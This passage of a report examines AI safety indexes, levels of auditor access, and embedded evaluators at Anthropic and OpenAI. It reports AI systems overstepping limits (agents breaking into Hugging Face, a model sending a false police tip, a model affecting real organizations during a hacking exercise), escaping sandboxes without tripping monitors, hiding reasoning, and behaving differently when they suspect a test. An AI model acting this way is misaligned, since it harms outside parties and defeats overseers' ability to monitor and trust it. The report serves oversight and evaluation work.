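| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.62 |

With equal weights, for example, Z.ai's C-, D- and D give it a score of (1.7 + 0.7 + 1.0) / 6, or 0.57. The two companies switch ranks once just over a third (0.35) of the weight of Current Harms moves to Safety Frameworks.

These totals are lower than the published ones because the letter grades are rounded down. Z.ai leads by 0.23 points on the exact scores, rather than 0.12, so moving half the weight would not quite put xAI ahead, though moving all of it probably would.

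Other parts of the ranking depend much less on how the domains are weighted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a higher grade than the other six companies in every domain, so no weighting could put Meta above Google DeepMind. OpenAI leads Anthropic only in Risk Assessment. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported OpenAI's score there as 2.54, and Anthropic's C+ means at least 2.3, so the lead is at most 0.24 points. OpenAI could therefore come first overall only if Risk Assessment counted at least ten times as much as each other domain.

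### SaferAI and the transparency index

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates only the safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company says how much risk it will accept, for instance as a number of deaths from a biological attack. Companies score higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". The median score was 18%, and a company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would get 54%.

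In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they reveal about their training data, computing power, testing and users (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025). A foundation model is a large model that can serve as the basis for many products. The researchers asked the companies to submit reports, and compiled the information themselves for the six that did not, including Anthropic. The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each.

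| | AI Safety Index | SaferAI | Transparency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures | Safety practices | Commitments in safety frameworks | Disclosure about models and their use |
| Edition | July 2026 | December 2025 | December 2025 |
| Anthropic | 1st of 9 | 1st of 12 (34%) | Middle group |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 2nd (33%) | Middle group, behind Google |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 3rd | 5th (20%) | Middle group |
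| Meta | 4th | 4th (21%) | Middle group (31 out of 100) |
| xAI | 7th | Joint 8th (16%) | Joint last (14 out of 100) |

The rankings differ most on xAI. In December 2025 it ranked fourth of eight in the AI Safety Index and joint last of 13 for transparency. These results are compatible, because xAI had published a safety framework but disclosed little about how it built its models.

SaferAI also puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas the AI Safety Index has them the other way round. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework spells out how disasters might unfold and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's leaves more to discretion. The AI Safety Index also gives credit for things outside the framework, such as research and outside testing. That cannot be the whole explanation, though. The institute borrowed SaferAI's indicators for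 its Safety Frameworks domain, and its reviewers still gave Google DeepMind a C there and Meta a C-. Either the reviewers judged the same kind of evidence differently or the companies' revisions in between changed the order. (SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026 too.)

Because of this borrowing, Anthropic's first-place rankings in the two indexes are not fully independent findings. Anthropic has also replaced the framework that SaferAI scored. The February 2026 version weakened the company's promise to pause development, and one of the institute's reviewers thought this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry.

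Scores from different years are also hard to compare. Meta's transparency score fell from 60 to 31 in a year and Mistral's from 55 to 18, according to Stanford University (2025). But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* explains that the researchers had revised the indicators and made several of them harder to meet. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed how much energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The total scores alone do not show how much of the decline came from reduced disclosure and how much from the stricter indicators.

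### Well-written policies and actual conduct

A company can raise its grade in all three indexes just by writing better documents. By SaferAI's figures, a company with the median score could triple its score by copying its rivals' best provisions. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they grade whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company gets credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

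The graders also cannot check whether companies keep their word. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The institute also leaves out how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI promised in its framework to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on them. Outsiders noticed only because the report was supposed to be public, and they will probably never know if a company skips an internal safety review.

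When a company's conduct does become public, it often looks worse than its policy. The institute's reviewers found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had a reasonable written policy but was enforcing an agreement that barred a critic from disparaging it.

The events of July 2026 also showed that a C+ did not mean a company had its internal tests under control. Within weeks of the cutoff for evidence, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police. These two companies had the highest grades. This does not show that companies with lower grades are safer, since OpenAI and Anthropic both run agents on a huge scale and disclosed what happened, and a company with an F might have kept quiet.

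The objection applies less to the Current Harms domain, where reviewers use public safety tests and reported incidents, which do not depend on a company's account of itself. A newer tracker goes further and compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents, so a company cannot improve its result by redrafting a policy. According to Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the tracker found large differences, with downloadable models doing worst.

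### Companies that refuse outside assessors

Defenders of these indexes can reply that inspectors who work inside companies see only the companies that let them in, whereas the institute graded even the four companies that ignored its survey. Checking private evidence would reveal more about Anthropic or OpenAI, but nothing about a company that refuses to share it.

An index also reveals what companies leave out, which few people would notice without a list of questions that other companies have answered. For example, xAI and Midjourney share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*.

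Some broken promises are public too. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, a group of AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues counted six that had not, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now known as Z.ai. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anyone can check this by comparing the old and new versions.

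This is a good reason to publish the grades, but they still don't measure safety. A company that discloses nothing about a safety practice may not have the practice or may just not have published it, and the two call for different responses. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three got an F. xAI also got an F for Current Harms, but that grade was based on reports of actual harm.

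The evidence supports using the indexes to sort companies into broad groups by what they disclose and promise, and to spot promises they have withdrawn. Regulators and customers have good reason to ask a company with a low grade for more documents, but a high grade doesn't justify skipping an inspection. The grades can't show whether Anthropic's models are safer than OpenAI's.

The institute could make its grades easier to interpret by labeling the evidence for each indicator as claimed by the company, found by an outsider, or missing. Readers could then see that Anthropic's B+ for Information Sharing is based largely on public documents, while its C+ for Risk Assessment depends heavily on the company's own account of its tests.

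## What public testing misses, and the access needed to see it

To check a company's report of its own tests, an assessor needs more access than customers have. How much more depends on the claim. With an ordinary customer account, an assessor can show that a chatbot gives bad advice about electrodes, but can learn very little about whether a company can keep its most powerful model under control.

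### Four kinds of access

Every customer has black-box access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs.

Gray-box access also lets evaluators see part of how the system works. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an evaluator may get to read the full text. Some evaluators also see the probability the model gave each possible next word, which shows how close it came to answering differently. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access with the reasoning visible.

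An assessor with white-box access has the model's weights and architecture and can examine its internal activity while it generates an answer. The assessor can also train a copy further to find out what the model can do.

Outside-the-box access covers whatever surrounds the model, such as training data, logs, internal documents and versions without safeguards.

An assessor can have one kind of access without the others, and documents sometimes matter more than model weights. METR judged Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and used its own tests as a supplement. By contrast, Brundage and colleagues found that at the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have.

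### One claim about biological weapons

If a company claims that its safeguards stop people from using its chatbot to make biological weapons, the claim matters most when the underlying model could help them. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. Anthropic released the model in two forms. Fable, for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks, while Mythos, for vetted customers, has looser ones.

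A black-box tester can send Fable dangerous requests in many disguises. One useful answer refutes the company's claim, but refusals, however many, only put an upper bound on how often the safeguards fail against those disguises. A better measure is how long a skilled attacker needs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, looks for "universal jailbreaks", which are general ways around a model's safety rules. The time its testers needed to find one rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), a British government announcement. AISI still found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. A black-box tester could therefore confirm that a safeguard holds for some hours against experts, which is a weaker claim than the company's.

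Gray-box access helps explain a refusal or a poor answer. If the model gives a vague reply about a laboratory step, a tester who sees only the reply cannot tell whether the model lacked the information or withheld it. The model's written reasoning may settle this. A tester who can also switch off the input and output filters can measure how many dangerous requests the model itself refuses and how many only the filters stop.

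An assessor who has the weights can train the refusals out of a copy of the model and have biologists judge its answers. This gives a rough idea of what a thief could do with a stolen model. The assessor can also look in the model's internal activity for signs that it recognizes a dangerous topic when its answers suggest it doesn't, although methods for reading that activity are still immature.

Outside-the-box access covers how the safeguards work in practice. With a version of the model that the company has never trained to refuse, assessors can see the worst case without retraining a copy. Logs can show whether the filters were running for every customer and which dangerous requests got through. Internal records can show who received the version with looser safeguards and how carefully the company vetted them. Some misuse looks innocent, so even with this access, no assessor could rule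 out misuse entirely.

### What a released product leaves out

A tester who buys a subscription gets one version of one model, and can't study what newly trained models could get away with inside an AI company before anybody outside knows they exist. METR has studied this with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. As part of that work, a tester spent three weeks at Anthropic imagining he was an evil Claude and working out how to run copies of himself undetected, according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin.

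Companies also have versions of their models without the public safeguards. AISI used such a version of Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise, without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A tester with an ordinary account would have faced those safeguards and might have seen only refusals.

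A subscriber also cannot check how secure the weights are or see the company's decisions, such as who approved a release, whether anyone overruled a warning and how the company divides its computing power. That division can reveal a large training run that the company has not announced.

### Four errors of partial assessment

Brundage and colleagues describe four types of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor can reach a wrong conclusion about a company despite correctly assessing the thing examined.

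The first, "portfolio blindness", is to judge a company by its most visible or best-behaved system. Companies keep many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, began in research systems. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the safeguards in the company's products would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, a test of the products would have given a reassuring result that did not apply to the research systems.

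Another error is to assume that the tested configuration is the one customers use. The configuration may have changed since the test, or the company may have supplied a different version for testing and nobody checked.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose a model refuses 90% of disguised requests for help with a weapon, and a separate filter catches 95% of them. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of requests get through (0.10 × 0.05). But if every disguise that fools the filter also fools the model, 5% get through. Separate tests of the model and the filter would give the same results in both cases, so the assessor has to test them together. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe.

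The fourth error is to infer from strong product security that a company's internal security is strong too. A company may limit how fast customers can send requests and watch closely for abuse while leaving its stored weights or training systems exposed. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have lost research secrets to theft, and they think there are probably more. Public filters offer little protection once a thief has the weights, because the thief can run the model without them.

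The proposed remedy is to assess the whole company, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. This is sensible for an auditor who has months to do it. A consumer tester cannot do this, but it can avoid the errors by saying exactly which product it tested and making no claims about the rest.

### Testing only the finished model

Apollo Research tests whether AI systems deceive or undermine the people in charge of them. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the behavior arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before release.

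Apollo sees three problems with public testing. First, some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a model internally. The model might start running copies of itself without permission, for example, or tamper with the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors every use of it and how staff respond to a warning. Third, models increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

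The point about timing is hard to dispute, but an outsider with earlier access might still have missed the problem. OpenAI's staff had full access, and the behavior that led to the break-in dated back to May, yet they did not stop the attack in July. Outsiders would have needed the time and inclination to look in the right place. Apollo also has an interest in the matter, since it is becoming the kind of evaluator it recommends.

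### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether its alignment was being evaluated, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

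The 96% figure comes from a single kind of test. A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and it can reach that conclusion without behaving differently. The figure therefore does not show that Mythos 5.2 misbehaves when nobody is watching, or that it would suspect an ordinary customer who asks about tax.

It does make a good result harder to interpret. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 trials and sees misbehavior in ten, or 1%. With the model suspicious in 96% of them,

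observed rate = 0.96 × rate when suspicious + 0.04 × rate when not suspicious.

If suspicion makes no difference, the failure rate is 1% with or without it. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test, all ten failures fall among the 40 trials in which it suspected nothing, and the failure rate there is 25%. The overall result fits either case. A result with no failures has the same weakness. A thousand trials without a failure would normally put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but if only the 40 trials in which the model suspected nothing are informative, the limit is about 7%.

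A tester should therefore report the two groups of trials separately. This only partly fixes the problem, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does, and the trials that aroused no suspicion may have been unusual in other ways.

There is evidence that models behave differently when they suspect a test. According to a summary of Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test and less when researchers added it. Anthropic used white-box methods on Mythos 5.2 and found signs that awareness had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. But the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, as cheema (2026) complained on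 LessWrong in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The complaint is reasonable, because readers need the size of the effect to know how far to discount the test results.

According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested after the hacking exercise, but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew about the test.

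Evaluation awareness undermines bad results much less than good ones. If a model misbehaves even though it suspects a test, the misbehavior still happened, although the model may take more liberties if it thinks no real people are involved. Honest mistakes are also less affected. A chatbot that has wrongly learned that an electrode may go over the shoulder blade will not correct itself because it detects a test. Evaluation awareness is therefore a much smaller problem for ECRI and Which? than for someone testing whether a model would deceive its developer.

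How often the model suspects a test during real work also matters, because a model that suspects one almost everywhere cannot easily behave well only in tests. To compare this rate with the rate during tests, testers would need logs of the real work, which only the company has.

### The declining value of written reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning is the most obvious way to learn whether it suspects it is being tested, but this kind of gray-box access is becoming less informative. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

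AISI also asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that limits what they can access, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Mythos 5.2 without safeguards escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of all runs. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped the weakest one unnoticed in about 16% of runs there (0.36 × 0.45).

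The technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that some properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than AISI expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehavior that requires long reasoning. But an assessor who has only logs and written reasoning will miss more than before, which strengthens the case for white-box access.

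### AI Assurance Levels

An audit report is much more useful if readers know what the auditor could have missed. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column gives their estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, control over filters, a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous abilities, some adversarial testing, interviews with key staff | Achievable, with early pilots complete |
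| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs and training data, safety documents, records of past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests, extensive adversarial testing, checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine anything | Continuous automated monitoring, study of models' internal activity, review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
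| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing, inspections at short notice | Several independent teams, hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

(AAL-1 already includes written reasoning, which counts as gray-box access under the definition used here.)

The levels differ most in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch sloppiness or cherry-picked results, but assumes nobody is actively hiding anything. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat, such as rival governments that have signed a treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.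 They estimate, very roughly, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

Since January, evaluators have moved toward AAL-2 without clearly reaching it. In November, Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI studying models in training, testing and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). That is long enough for AAL-2 and in some ways deep enough. But the team is studying only whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, while an AAL-2 audit would also examine the company's practices more broadly.

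METR's work shows a similar change. For its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) used ordinary API access and some information from Anthropic, much as an AAL-1 auditor would. It referred readers to a later assessment, based on much more internal information, for its broader view.

No company appears to have had a full AAL-2 audit by early December 2026, so the forecast for that level looks somewhat optimistic. Reaching AAL-3 by early 2027 seems unlikely because it would require white-box access to every model and the authority to examine any decision.

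### What deep access can spoil

An evaluator with inside access may examine a version of the model that the public never uses. METR tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and made its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release. A company that knows who the evaluator is could also supply a better-behaved version, or forget that the evaluator's account has different settings. The consumer group Which? avoids this problem by posing as a new customer.

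Auditors with inside access can use the same method to check whether the model they were given matches the one the public uses. Suppose an auditor asks the audited model a question 200 times, and a colleague asks the public product the same question 200 times from an ordinary account. The question has two reasonable answers. If the audited model chooses the first answer 70% of the time and the public product chooses it 50% of the time, the gap is more than four standard errors, so the two systems almost certainly differ. The auditor then has to ask the company why. Brundage and colleagues include such statistical comparisons in their methods for AAL-2.

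Outside testing is also much easier to expand. At $1 million each, AAL-2 audits of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost at least $9 million, and few people have the skills to do them. Anyone with a subscription can run a black-box test. Public broadcasters in 18 countries could check AI assistants' news answers in their own languages without asking any company for access. A small team inside one company would have trouble covering as many countries and languages.

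Deep access also creates security risks, because an evaluator's copy of the weights is another copy that could be stolen. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) favor going beyond black-box tests but accept that this requires protection for both sides. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because a company that sees them can prepare its model for them. One solution is a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer where the evaluator's test can run on the company's model without either side seeing the other's material. Brundage and colleagues note that Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

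Even with full access, outsiders will know less about a model's training than the people who trained it. Apollo Research concedes this but argues that spotting a deceptive model takes different skills from building one, and that an evaluator who works with several companies can develop those skills faster. This is plausible if several companies give the same evaluator access.

Supporters of deep access generally want it alongside outside testing. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026), signed by more than a hundred researchers and others, asks companies to give resident evaluators the access of highly privileged employees. It also calls for more public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. This combination seems right, because outsiders can find the failures that users meet every day, while resident evaluators can investigate those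 that users never see.

### What government institutes can see

AISI has studied more than 30 frontier systems since 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tests models before release. Brundage and colleagues note that government institutes had been trying out deeper access than most evaluators get, including access to written reasoning and internal documents.

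A government institute's clearest advantage is access to state secrets. Testers can better judge whether a chatbot's answer would help someone make a weapon if they know where past weapons programs got stuck, but governments keep much of that knowledge classified. They also classify much of their intelligence about which groups are trying to obtain a weapon or steal a model. A private tester can hire biologists but normally cannot see this material. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 audits to need government involvement partly for this reason.

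The advantage is smaller for access to the models themselves. AISI has tested models before release and without safeguards, which consumer groups cannot do, but private evaluators such as METR also see unreleased models. The evaluators now working inside companies may well see more of how staff use models day to day than a government institute does.

Brundage and colleagues think that private auditors should do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and would gain too much power over AI if they both made the rules and carried out every audit. Government testers can also cause harm. The nine runs in which Mythos 5 affected real people happened in a test by AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work about two months later, with live monitoring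 and tighter limits on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

A government institute may also be unable to tell the public everything it learns. The newest model in AISI's sandbox tests, code-named DERWENT, escaped without triggering an alarm in 32% of its attempts, but AISI did not disclose which company made it. That is enough information for a body like ECRI to rank the hazard, but not for a customer to choose between two products.

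## What evaluators working inside AI companies may see and publish

In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies said they wanted outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. He committed Anthropic to it whatever the others did. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models, according to a passage that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

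On September 12, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI, too, would embed evaluators, according to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also spoke in favor of the practice.

Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), companies promised in it to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording is looser than Amodei's pledge, because a company could hire an auditor, give it little more than a customer's access and claim to have kept its promise.

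Anthropic argues for embedding evaluators on the grounds that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of the information would help malicious people, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Embedded evaluators can read this information and publish evidence and conclusions. The public benefits only if they can see and publish enough.

### Five minimum conditions

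The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on September 18, six days after Altman's promise. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set five conditions for credible embedded evaluation:

- AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment depends on what it finds. The evaluator has full editorial control.
- Each company takes in several organizations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
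- Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak to the company's board unfiltered. The company has a limited time to make redactions, and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
- The company does not retaliate against reasonable work that makes it look bad, for instance by suing, and the evaluator has funding that would survive such a dispute.
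- Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, apart from customers' and other outsiders' sensitive data. They can also talk to staff one to one.

The letter also cites AEF-1, the Forum's standard set of terms for evaluations, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce were among the first to use. If evaluators describe their working conditions in the same way, readers can compare their agreements. Companies do not have to accept those terms, and the signatories want somebody to codify and enforce such conditions.

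The condition on access is probably the hardest for a company to accept. The condition on redactions is easier to accept than it looks, because a company can describe most of what it knows about training as intellectual property and redact it.

### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a six-member METR team employee-like access. The team works in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and is in early talks with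 others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations in mid-November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI agreements whose terms are clearest. (A dash marks a term left out of the comparison.)

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
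| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, including internal tools | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Payment | None | — | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
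| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | Risk assessments, with no veto | Two reports | One report, covering released models only |
| Escalation | — | Can say publicly how OpenAI's limits affect its conclusions | OpenAI's executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

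Apollo is testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that models do not show this behavior in tough tests, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

Apollo's terms bar it from publishing what OpenAI staff say in conversation, such as an engineer's remark that a monitor was off for a week, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. This protects readers from rumor, but it also gives OpenAI some control over findings that only its staff can supply. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

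METR's first assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehavior in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful results. METR can sample versions of the model from different points in the run and read transcripts and monitoring records. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run.

METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed to another assessment of how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. An earlier three-week exercise by METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the monitoring in place on and before July 21. OpenAI has reported fixing the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR could check the fixes during a follow-up visit.

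Goodfire studies models' internal activity. OpenAI says this work is primarily for its own researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it should not count for much as outside oversight.

### Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI models behave, set out the terms of its pilot in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff will review some of OpenAI's tests to see how well they detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to elicit. OpenAI runs these tests on models after their main training.

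This is a sensible use of a six-week visit. A few outsiders can read OpenAI's tests, run some of their own and look through old transcripts for failures that OpenAI's tests missed, though they cannot test everything its models might do. If they find many such failures, OpenAI's other reassuring results become less convincing.

Transluce's access includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce warns that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

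OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee beforehand and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. Some screening is reasonable for people who will handle unreleased models. But a company could use it to keep out a known critic, and readers would find it hard to tell whether it had.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but the agreement's most damaging restriction bars it from publishing results about internal-only models. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal, so if Transluce found similar behavior in such a model this winter, it could not publish the result.

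The finding would still reach somebody outside OpenAI's management, because Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, either directly or after raising them with executives. This meets much of the Forum's condition about speaking to the board. How much it helps depends on how the committee responds to a bad report, and the public may never learn what that response was.

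Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027. It would involve broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

### Altman's pledge and OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI presents the four agreements as a first phase and as a way to keep its commitments under the White House Accord. Assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs.

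Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. He accepts that the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, but they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised on September 12. OpenAI did not mention that promise in its announcement, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company is backing away from it. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

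He is right about the gap, since Transluce itself denies having employee-like access. I am less certain that OpenAI is retreating. A company that has never had outsiders in its research systems has good reason to begin with limited projects, and Apollo's access to training data and checkpoints goes well beyond what evaluators used to get. The agreement for early 2027 will be better evidence. If Transluce still needs OpenAI's approval for each request then, the first phase will be hard to call a step toward Altman's promise.

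OpenAI's scheme does better on the Forum's condition about using several evaluators. Apollo, METR and Transluce will look for misaligned behavior using different methods, so together they are less likely to miss a problem than a single team would be.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far of what an embedded team can learn is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026. METR wanted to know how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. If AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, progress could outpace everyone's precautions.

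Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff spent as much time on the work at Anthropic as roughly 2.5 full-time employees would have. They held around 15 interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, the computing power used to train models, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave the team free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analyzing the data.

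METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal that somebody can score. AP (2026) left out that qualification when it summarized the finding in one sentence, reporting that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago.

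The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

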